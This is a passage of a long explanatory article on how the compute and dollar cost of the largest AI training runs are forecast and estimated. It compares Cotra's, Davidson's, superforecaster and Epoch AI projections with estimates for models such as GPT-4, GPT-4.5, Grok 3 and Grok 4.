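The best guess started higher and grew more slowly. It was $380 million for the largest run of 2025, with a 90% range of $55 million to $1.5 billion, and growth of 1.6x a year after that. At that rate, the cost would pass 1% of US GDP in 2040. The $380 million includes a correction for biases in the earlier cost estimates, so the increase from Minerva's $3.3 million doesn't reflect forecast growth alone. Epoch AI said these adjustments relied partly on intuition. The $380 million estimate is close to Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million.

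### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast questions about dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were superforecasters, people who had done well in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts on these dangers. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation. They discussed the questions in teams, and each team summarized its arguments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's accuracy.

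Two of the questions cover the same inputs as Cotra's model. One was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment, whether or not the model was released, by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The other was the lowest price of a given amount of computing speed on a widely used processor at the same dates. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. Each gave a median, a 5th percentile and a 95th percentile, and the ranges below run from the group's median 5th percentile to its median 95th percentile.

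*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts the answers into Cotra's units. The median superforecaster expected:

- the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, or $70 million at the high end of the range;
- spending to double every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050;
- a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the end of 2024, with a range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸;
- the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years from 2024 to 2050, with a range of 2.6 to 7.5 years.

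At these rates the largest run would cost about $300 million in 2050, which was Cotra's conservative forecast for 2025. Multiplying the first and third medians gives a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024. That is roughly the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than five months after the tournament closed. Nobody in the tournament forecast the size of the largest run directly, and those who expected high spending may not have expected cheap chips as well.

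The teams' explanations suggest that much of the disagreement came from different starting points. Forecasters with low estimates applied a modest multiplier to what they believed the largest runs cost at the time. Those with high estimates started from what a company or government could afford, as Cotra had done for 2040, and assumed spending would rise quickly toward it.

The multiplier method depends on knowing the current cost, and some teams thought training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Growing from $10 million in late 2022 to $35 million at the end of 2024 takes about 1.8x a year. The forecasters' median path then slows sharply, to an average of 1.09x a year until 2050. Cotra thought unpublished runs were already 2 to 8 times as expensive as the largest published one. Some forecasters mentioned that the most expensive experiments might not be public,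 but they gave this as a reason for a lower forecast, even though the question counted unpublished runs.

Teams that expected low spending also argued that companies were cutting costs and that a shortage of training data might keep language models small. Better algorithms and cheaper chips might also let developers improve their models without spending more. One team cited a post on AI Impacts, the website that published Carey's analysis, for the claim that growth couldn't last many more years. Some also thought it unwise to run experiments for longer than a few months, which would limit the cost of any one run, though a developer could still spend more in that time by using more chips. Teams that expected more spending pointed to competition between rich companies, the value that AI products would create, and the chance of a national or international megaproject.

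In the chip forecasts, some participants used outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did. Others expected chips to improve slowly because of physical limits, a war over Taiwan or weaker demand, while optimists hoped for new technologies such as optical computing.

The superforecasters' figure was lower than Cotra's 2022 figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar partly because the question asked for the retail price at a chip's release. Cotra estimates that large companies pay 2 to 3 times less. Adjusting for that reduces the gap from about 5.4x to between 1.8x and 2.7x, so the superforecasters were still more pessimistic than she was. The question also didn't cover gains from specializing chips for machine learning, so they had no reason to consider them.

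The experts' median for the largest run was $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which compares the tournament's answers with the inputs of another timeline model. It puts yearly spending growth at 6.4% to 11% for superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for experts. The experts started much higher and came down after discussion, while the superforecasters moved up slightly. Only 14 to 21 experts answered the questions that match Cotra's inputs, and only 5 or 6 of them specialized in AI, so their median is weak evidence of what AI researchers believed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

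Putting the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model moves its median date for affordable transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2090. Their forecast of slow growth in spending contributes more to this delay than any other input. The superforecasters did not propose the 2090 date themselves, and they gave transformative AI, defined as world economic growth above 15% in a single year, less than a 4% chance by 2070. Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%.

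### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra set the path of spending in her model in advance, while Davidson's 2023 model calculates spending and technical progress together. In his model, investment and human research improve chips and algorithms, and AI does more of that research as it automates more tasks. Cotra had said in 2022 that a better version of her own model would work this way.

Davidson modeled how long the transition to full automation would take once it had begun. His central estimate was that automating every task in the economy would need about 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute, and that automating 20% of tasks would need 10,000 times less. In the model, investment accelerates once AI can do a small but noticeable share of economic tasks and investors recognize its value, a point often called the wake-up. With his original inputs, full automation arrives around 2040.

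Before that acceleration, growth in the model is slow. Effective compute in the original interactive version grows about 2.5x a year, according to a later update that replaced Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measured trends. This figure includes gains from better algorithms. If algorithms improved at the rates Cotra assumed, halving the required compute every 2 to 3.5 years, training compute itself would grow only 1.8x to 2.1x a year. That is about as fast as Cotra's path after 2025, so Davidson's original inputs leave out the rapid growth she expected before then.

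At a constant 2.5x a year, the 10,000-fold increase from 20% to full automation would take ten years. A much shorter transition would depend on the extra investment and on AI speeding up research.

This structure makes Davidson's spending inputs harder to test than Cotra's. Fast growth in 2024 could be the acceleration the model describes if the wake-up had already happened by then, but otherwise the measured growth should be compared with 2.5x. A fair test requires dating the wake-up independently of the growth in spending, for example from the share of tasks that AI could do at the time.

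### The projected growth factors

The dollar figures beside the two trends from Sevilla and colleagues are Epoch AI's fits to the costs of largely the same models. In the compute column, the figure for Epoch AI's cost forecast rests on the assumption that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and the figure for the superforecasters is the product of their two growth rates. From 2025 to 2030, growth of 3.6x a year would make the largest run about 600 times larger, compared with less than four times larger at 1.3x a year.

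| Projection | Years covered | Compute, growth per year | Dollars, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *AI and compute* | Fitted to 2012–2018, possibly continuing for several years | 11.5x | Not given |
| Lohn and Musser, cost of OpenAI's trend | From 2022 to a break by 2024 or 2025 | 11.5x | 8.2x to 11.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary milestone models | Fitted to 2010–2022 | 4.3x | 3.1x |
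| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models | Fitted to 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 1.6x |
| Epoch AI, projection with a slowdown | 2025–2030 | 3.6x | Not given |
| Epoch AI, projection with a slowdown | 2030–2040 | 2.4x | Not given |
| Epoch AI, cost forecast | 2025–2040 | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| Cotra, original inputs | 2020–2025 | 3.5x to 5.3x | 2.6x to 4.0x |
| Cotra, original inputs | From 2025, before the cap on spending | 1.7x to 1.9x | 1.3x to 1.4x |
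| XPT superforecasters | 2024–2050 | 1.3x | 1.09x |
| XPT experts | After 2024 | Not given | 1.06x to 1.20x |
| Davidson, original inputs | Until investment accelerates | 1.8x to 2.1x (2.5x for effective compute) | Not given |

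## How to estimate the compute of the largest training runs

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their largest models, so the figures compared with the projections are mostly estimates. Researchers mostly use the two methods that OpenAI used in 2018, counting either the arithmetic operations that the model and its data required or the operations that the chips could have done during the run. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of its database documentation, covers both methods. Epoch AI prefers the first when it has enough information, because the second usually requires guessing how fast the chips actually ran.

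### Counting operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

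**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ gives about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which agrees with the 3,600 petaFLOPS-days that Lohn and Musser used.

The shortcut is less accurate for small models. The 2017 transformer has 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it on 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from the tables that turn each word into a list of numbers. They hold about 62 million of the parameters, but the model does almost no arithmetic with them because it only looks values up. In a model as large as GPT-3, these tables hold well under 1% of the parameters.

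Larger errors come from miscounting the inputs. Some recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token, and only that fraction belongs in the formula. Papers also differ in whether they count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation or two. Epoch AI counts two, to match how chip makers usually report speed, so a figure that counts one needs doubling.

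The formula can also be used to estimate the number of training tokens from a model's compute. In its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Dividing by 6 and by the model's 405 billion parameters gives about 16 trillion tokens, some fifty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Meta published enough detail for this kind of check, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer publish enough for their largest models.

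### Counting chip time

If the model's size is secret, its hardware may not be. The formula is:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Epoch AI illustrates this with ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed that the model used 16-bit numbers, for which a V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and that the chips averaged 30% of that speed. This gives an estimated training compute of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

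Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of their hardware's peak speed, so guessing the utilization adds an error of less than a factor of two. Not knowing the number format can add a larger error. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers reported using one V100 GPU for a week but didn't report the number format, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty.

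For GPT-4, OpenAI has published neither the size of the model nor the hardware. Leaked figures, which the company has not confirmed, put the run at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. With utilization of a third and a run of 95 days (8.2 million seconds):

25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 × 8.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is also Epoch AI's estimate. Assuming 90 days at 30% for the low end and 100 days at 50% for the high end gives a range of 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.4 × 10²⁵. The range is this narrow only because it assumes the leaked figures are correct. If OpenAI used half as many chips, the correct estimate would be half as large, but the calculation would not reveal the error.

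### Benchmark scores as a last resort

When a developer reveals neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that would produce the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across tests.

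Newer algorithms get a higher score from the same compute, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It then tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

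The method can also underestimate a large run. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-4.5 probably cost only slightly less than a run it estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI got far less computation per dollar on GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 could therefore have been several times larger than the list suggests, so the list may misidentify the largest run of early 2025.

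Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before answering, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer. For a few other models, it estimated training compute from the developer's statements about cost. For example, it used Anthropic's comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Such estimates can't be used to check a forecast of FLOP per dollar because they already rely on an assumption about it.

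### How much to trust an estimate

Epoch AI gives each model in its database a confidence grade. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have stood for 90% intervals:

| Grade | Error either way | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | The developer reported the value, or only the utilization is missing |
| Likely | 10x | Several details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31x | The main inputs are guesses or secondhand reports |

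Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that grade means GPT-4's training compute could be anywhere from about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly twice GPT-3's, to 6.5 × 10²⁶, more than any model had used by mid-2025. That range is wider than anyone's uncertainty about GPT-4. Epoch AI also bases each grade on the least certain of three values (training compute, number of parameters and amount of training data), so a model whose compute is fairly well known can still get a poor grade because another value is uncertain. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI uses different labels and calls the GPT-4 estimate "low-precision", a grade above speculative.

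A large error in the compute estimate for one model has a modest effect on a growth rate measured over several years. If the estimate for the last model in a five-year series is three times too high, the annual growth factor between the first and last models is 1.25 times too high. A 31-fold error would roughly double the annual growth factor.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

The two largest training runs with compute estimates by mid-2025 both belong to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had brought its Colossus data center online over the Labor Day weekend in early September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that succeeded the A100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Musk later announced that Grok 3 had finished pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "with 10X more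 compute than Grok 2".

Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Musk's multiple implies about 3 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 3 is higher, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, based on training time, available hardware and xAI's statements. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization 100,000 of them would do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 88 days and 4.6 × 10²⁶ in about 135. xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, roughly 165 days after Colossus came online. Either figure is possible, but the larger one requires most of the data center to have spent most of that time on Grok 3.

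Grok 4 followed on July 9, 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any known training run. Like other reasoning models, Grok 4 went through a second stage of training called reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems, and training reinforces the successful attempts. RL might have doubled Grok 4's total compute, whereas it added little for most earlier models because developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for everything after it.

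xAI wrote in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used its cluster, by then 200,000 chips, to run RL "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, cited xAI's claim that it had used ten times as much compute for RL on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. Neither statement gives a FLOP count, and the size of the tenfold increase depends on how much compute Grok 3's RL used. If xAI pre-trained Grok 4 with the same 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP as Grok 3, and Grok 3's RL used 1% as much compute as its pre-training, Grok 4's total would be about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If Grok 3's RL used 10% as much, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁶.

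"At pretraining scale" could also refer to chip time. Chips do much less arithmetic per hour during RL because the model mostly generates attempts one token at a time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that developers get 5% to 20% of peak speed in RL. (The article's appendix uses 1% to 10%.) If pre-training ran at 40%, the same number of chip-hours of RL would add only an eighth to a half as much FLOP as pre-training did.

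There is also reason to think that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is too high. In its analysis of the resources behind Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, scaling up from what it knew about Grok 3. At peak speed with 16-bit numbers, those chip-hours would produce 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A total of 5 × 10²⁶ therefore implies average utilization of 57%, above the usual 30% to 50% even before allowing for the lower speed of RL. At 30% to 50%, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers for some of the arithmetic would raise the peak speed and remove much of the discrepancy, but xAI didn't state the number format in its announcement.

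Epoch AI warned that its figures for Grok 4 rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. A range of about 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ covers the readings above, with 5 × 10²⁶ near the geometric midpoint.

### Choosing the models behind a trend

The growth rate of the largest training runs depends on which runs are in the sample. The strictest choice is the running record, which includes only models that used more compute than any before them. It measures the same quantity Cotra projected, but it leaves so few data points that one wrong estimate can shift the whole series. Epoch AI now usually defines a frontier model as one that was among the top 5 or top 10 by training compute at release. Its broadest sample is notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, historically important or widely used, or that set a record on a recognized test.

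In its 2024 update, Epoch AI found that the size of the top group barely affected the estimated growth rate. For every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, training compute grew between 5.15x and 5.44x a year from 2010 to May 2024. Training compute for notable models as a whole grew 4.1x a year over the same period.

The rule for choosing the top group had a larger effect on the growth estimate. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues' rule for very large models gave an estimate of 2.3x a year. The same rule gives 3.7x when applied to the newer data, for 2010 to May 2024, while using the top 10 gives 5.3x. After five years, growth of 5.3x a year produces a run six times larger than growth of 3.7x does.

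Restricting the sample to language models makes sense because they have received most of the investment since 2020, but it inflates growth rates for periods that start earlier. Language models used much less training compute than the largest models of other kinds in 2017 and caught up around mid-2020. That catch-up accounts for part of the 9.5x annual growth in the training compute of notable language models from June 2017 to May 2024. After mid-2020, the training compute of the top 10 language models grew 5.0x a year.

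The start year matters even without that catching up, because the training compute of frontier models of all kinds grew more slowly after about 2018. The slowdown appeared in every random resample Epoch AI used to test it. Its size depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and on whether the fitted line can jump at the break or only bend. The four combinations give recent growth rates of 3.3x, 4.2x, 4.3x and 4.8x a year. Epoch AI preferred the 4.2x version, which excludes the AlphaGo programs and lets the line only bend. In a separate analysis of what drove the growth, Epoch AI found a rate of 4.17x a year since 2018, which changed little for start years from 2017 to 2019 or for the top 5, 10 or 15 models.

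Epoch AI's list of training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, but eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute estimate and so can't affect the fitted trend line. If one of the eight was a record run, the measured trend is too low, and readers couldn't tell from the published data.

### Regression and endpoints

Once the sample is fixed, there are two common ways to calculate growth. A regression fits a straight line through all the models, plotting the logarithm of training compute against release date, and the slope gives the annual growth factor. The endpoint method uses only the first and last models. It divides the last model's compute by the first's and takes the nth root, where n is the number of years between them.

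Training compute rose about 1,700-fold in 5.1 years, from 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in late May 2020 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025. The annual growth factor is 1,700^(1/5.1), or about 4.3x. Using the range for Grok 4 estimated above instead of the central figure gives 3.8x to 4.8x.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth per year since the previous row | Growth per year since GPT-3 |
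|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.6x | 4.6x |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.0x | 4.7x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2x | 4.3x |

The endpoint method is sensitive to where the series stops. Ending with Grok 3 gives a growth rate of 4.7x, and ending five months later with Grok 4 gives 4.3x, because the two models used almost the same compute. Five months is too short to tell whether growth has slowed. Record runs are rare, so the endpoint rate falls a little every month until the next one.

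Epoch AI's headline regression covers language models that were in the top 5 at release, and finds that compute has grown 5x a year since 2020. The growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was 4.3x a year. Both figures can be right, because GPT-3 was very large for its date. At 5x a year, compute would grow about 3,700-fold in 5.1 years, 2.2 times the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4. For both rates to hold, the ratio of GPT-3's compute to the fitted line must have been 2.2 times the ratio for Grok 4. Lyzhov's comparison of AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3 had the same problem, since it also started from an unusually large model.

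The endpoint rate is better for judging a forecast of the largest run in 2025 that starts from the largest run in 2020, because it measures the growth the forecaster needed to predict. The regression is safer for projecting the next few years, because it doesn't depend on a single uncertain figure for Grok 4. The endpoint rate still lies within the regression's 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

### Epoch AI's successive results

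Epoch AI has revised its headline rate for training compute several times since 2022. The sample behind it has also changed:

| Sample | Years | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2022 analysis | 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 3.8x to 5.3x |
| Notable models, 2024 update | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable models since the 2022 analysis | February 2022–May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
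| Top 10 of all kinds | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Top 10 of all kinds, without AlphaGo | About 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top 10 language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| Frontier language models, current figure | Since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x |

Epoch AI described the first result as about 4x a year, recommended 4x to 5x in 2024 as a summary of everything in that update, and now uses 5x. The increase mostly reflects a change in what Epoch AI was measuring, from notable models of all kinds to the largest language models. When it kept the sample constant, the rate hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, gives a growth rate of 4.4x a year since 2010 for notable models, the same as in 2022. The top language models were already growing 5.0x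 a year in the 2024 update. Epoch AI could not rule out that growth had accelerated, but an accelerating curve didn't fit the data reliably better than a constant rate.

Epoch AI calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of models from its data, allowing repeats, fits the line again, and does this hundreds of times to see how much the slope varies. A bootstrap interval shows how much the result depends on which models are in the data. It doesn't include the effect of choosing a different definition of frontier, or of an error that affects many estimates in the same direction. This is how the top 10 can have two narrow intervals that barely touch, 4.9x to 5.7x from 2010 and 3.6x to 4.9x from about 2018.

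After five years, growth of 6x per year, the top of the headline interval, leads to a run about 7.6 times as large as growth of 4x per year, the bottom.

### Common mistakes

Probably the most common error is comparing a projection of the largest run with the growth of all notable models, because the notable-model figure is the easiest to find. That figure covers many small research models along with a few very large ones, and its level is far below the largest run in any year. The two growth rates are currently close (4.4x and 5x), so the mistake is easy to miss.

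Estimating growth from the best-performing models instead of the largest ones gives a rate that is far too low. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of about 1.6x a year at most, while the compute of the largest runs was growing 5x a year. Developers had found it cheaper to raise a model's performance by improving it after pre-training. OpenAI's flagship GPT models, the most familiar series, make growth look too fast. The 2024 update estimated 10.9x a year for them, with a wide interval of 4.0x to 62.6x because the series had only five models.

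Developers' announcements also contain multiples that are not ratios of total FLOP. R&D World quotes Musk's claim at the launch of Grok 4 that it had "100 times more training than Grok 2". If that meant total FLOP, Grok 4 would have used 3 × 10²⁷, six times Epoch AI's estimate. A run of that size would take about 440 days on 200,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. Colossus had been online for about 310 days when Grok 4 came out, and it had started with half as many chips. Musk reached 100 by multiplying a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4, but the second increase was in RL compute alone. xAI also said that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times more compute-efficient. That gain belongs in effective compute and should not be included in the run's FLOP, because the chips performed no extra operations.

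## How to estimate what the largest training runs cost

A run's cost depends mostly on how many chips the developer used and for how long, so researchers start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. The leaked figures for GPT-4 (25,000 A100s for about 95 days) come to 57 million chip-hours. GPT-4 cost about $40 million, $80 million to $98 million, or $800 million, depending on how one prices those hours.

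*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates costs under all three measures for the largest models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Its formulas are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Three prices for GPT-4

Amortized cost charges a run only for the value its chips lose while the run is going on, plus the electricity. Chips lose value because newer ones do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assumed that they lose 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth 72% of its price after one year:

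**value at start = purchase price per chip × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)**

**amortized hardware cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32**

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10). The second formula is an approximation that works for runs of a few months. For a year-long run, it gives a loss of 32%, while the exact figure is 28%.

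Cottier and colleagues report that the hardware and energy used to train GPT-4 cost $40 million, a figure that can be reproduced from the price of the chips. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66 and the network between servers by another 1.23, for a total of about $30,600 per chip. Buyers could get A100s from about August 2020, and GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the hardware was about 1.7 years old when the run began and worth 57% of that total, or $17,500 per chip. The run used 6,500 chip-years, which gives a hardware cost of $37 million. If each chip and its share of the server drew 0.6 kilowatts on average, cooling and power distribution added 10%, and electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, energy adds $3 million, which brings the total to $40 million.

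Rental cost is simpler:

**rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour**

Cottier and colleagues used the listed price for a three-year commitment because cloud companies had quoted them prices well below the standard public rates. Their estimate for BLOOM, an open language model trained in 2022 on the same type of chip as GPT-4, implies a price of $1.71 per A100-hour. At that price, training GPT-4 would have cost $98 million. Across all the models they studied, rental cost averaged about twice amortized cost, which suggests a rental cost of $80 million for GPT-4.

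The purchase price is the cost of buying the whole cluster. For GPT-4, that is 25,000 chips at $30,600 per chip, or $766 million, and Cottier and colleagues round their own estimate to $800 million. This is about twenty times the amortized cost because the chips had already lost 43% of their value before the run started and lost only about 8% of the remainder during it. Microsoft, which supplied the chips to OpenAI, could use them for other work afterward.

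The 2024 paper gives costs in 2023 dollars, and Cotra's forecasts are in 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose about 18% between those years:

| Measure | GPT-4, 2023 dollars | GPT-4, 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized chips plus energy | $40M | $34M |
| Cloud rental | $80M to $98M | $68M to $83M |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800M | $680M |

### The measure that matches Cotra's forecast

Cotra priced compute at what customers paid to rent a V100 and counted only the final run, so her original estimate of willingness to spend is a rental cost. In 2022 she assumed that large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the public rental price, which is close to the gap Cottier and colleagues found between rental and amortized cost. Her revised price fits amortized cost, or the rate a very large customer could negotiate.

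The purchase price fits neither version. On the amortized measure, GPT-4 cost about a thirtieth of the $1 billion she projected for 2025. Comparing her figure with the $680 million cluster behind GPT-4 would wrongly suggest that spending had nearly reached her projection two years early.

Rental cost is probably the fairest measure for testing the $1 billion forecast, since she made it using rental prices. Amortized cost is lower, and it is a better guide to what a run cost a developer that owns its chips. The choice could change the comparison by a factor of two for a run in 2022, but the two measures are nearly equal for the largest run of 2025.

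### How far the estimates can be off

Very few developers have reported both the hardware and the cost of a run. Cottier and colleagues found two cases to check their method against:

| Model | Developer's cost | Rental estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | about $1.2M | $2.0M | $0.8M |
| OPT-175B (Meta's copy of GPT-3) | $1.98M | $1.5M | $0.7M |

BLOOM's $1.2 million is inferred from a grant of about €3 million and the final run's 37% share of the project's energy use. Amortized cost is too low for both BLOOM and OPT. The OPT figure comes from an hourly rate of $2,500 in Meta's training log, which resembles a rental price, so a rental estimate should come closer to it. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 cost roughly 200 to 400 times as much as these two models, so the comparison can't show which measure is more accurate for the largest runs.

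Cottier and colleagues put a 90% range of 0.3x to 4x around an amortized estimate for a model that used GPUs, so the range for GPT-4's $40 million is $12 million to $160 million. The range for purchase prices is narrower, at 0.5x to 2x, because the calculation doesn't need the length of the run or the rate at which chips lose value. That rate has little effect on the amortized estimates, because faster depreciation makes older chips cheaper at the start of a run but uses up more of their value during it, and the two effects partly cancel. Changing the rate from 0.14 to 0.10 lowers the estimates by 15% on average, and changing it to 0.18 raises them by 10%.

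The cost of training Google's models is harder to estimate because Google makes its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't publish what they cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that manufacturing one TPU v4 chip cost about $2,200 and that a GPU with the same performance would have sold for about $12,100. They used the geometric mean of the two, about $5,200. This is part of the reason their estimate for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, is only $30 million.

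All these figures leave out the data center building, the training data, any interest on loans, and salaries. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail.

### GPT-4.5 and Grok 4

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the compute. It concluded from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, so it lasted 90 to 165 days. An H100 rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour. All three ranges span the 10th to the 90th percentile.

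Multiplying the geometric midpoints gives 185 million H100-hours at $2.12 each, or about $390 million, close to the $400 million usually quoted for GPT-4.5. If the three inputs vary independently, the 80% range is roughly $200 million to $750 million. Rental cost is the right measure because OpenAI owned very little hardware in 2024 and rented its compute.

Epoch AI estimated in two ways that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. One method multiplies 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. The other adds the hardware's depreciation during the run, at a rate based on how fast hardware improves, to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity accounts for about $40 million of the total and depreciation for about $450 million, or $1.80 per H100-hour.

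The agreement shows that H100 rental prices had fallen close to the cost of owning the chips, unlike A100 prices in 2022. It is only weak evidence that $490 million is right, because both calculations start from the same 246 million chip-hours, and an error in that figure would affect both.

At 40% of peak speed, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 350 million H100-hours instead of 246 million, and at $2 an hour the run would cost $700 million. Combining the high compute figure with the low cost figure overstates how many FLOP a dollar bought.

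In 2020 dollars, GPT-4.5 cost about $320 million to train and Grok 4 about $390 million. The purchase price of Grok 4's cluster is much higher. An H100 sold for about $28,000 in 2024. At that price, 200,000 of them would cost about $11 billion, including the average markups for servers and networking that Cottier and colleagues used.

Cottier and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. No published cost estimate for a 2024 run is near that figure. He may have known of plans that were later delayed or of runs whose cost no outsider has estimated, or he may have been counting more than the final run.

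### How fast costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues estimated growth from models that ranked among the ten largest at release:

| Measure | Models | Growth per year since 2016 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized chips plus energy | 41 | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x |
| Amortized, without models that used TPUs | 22 | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x |
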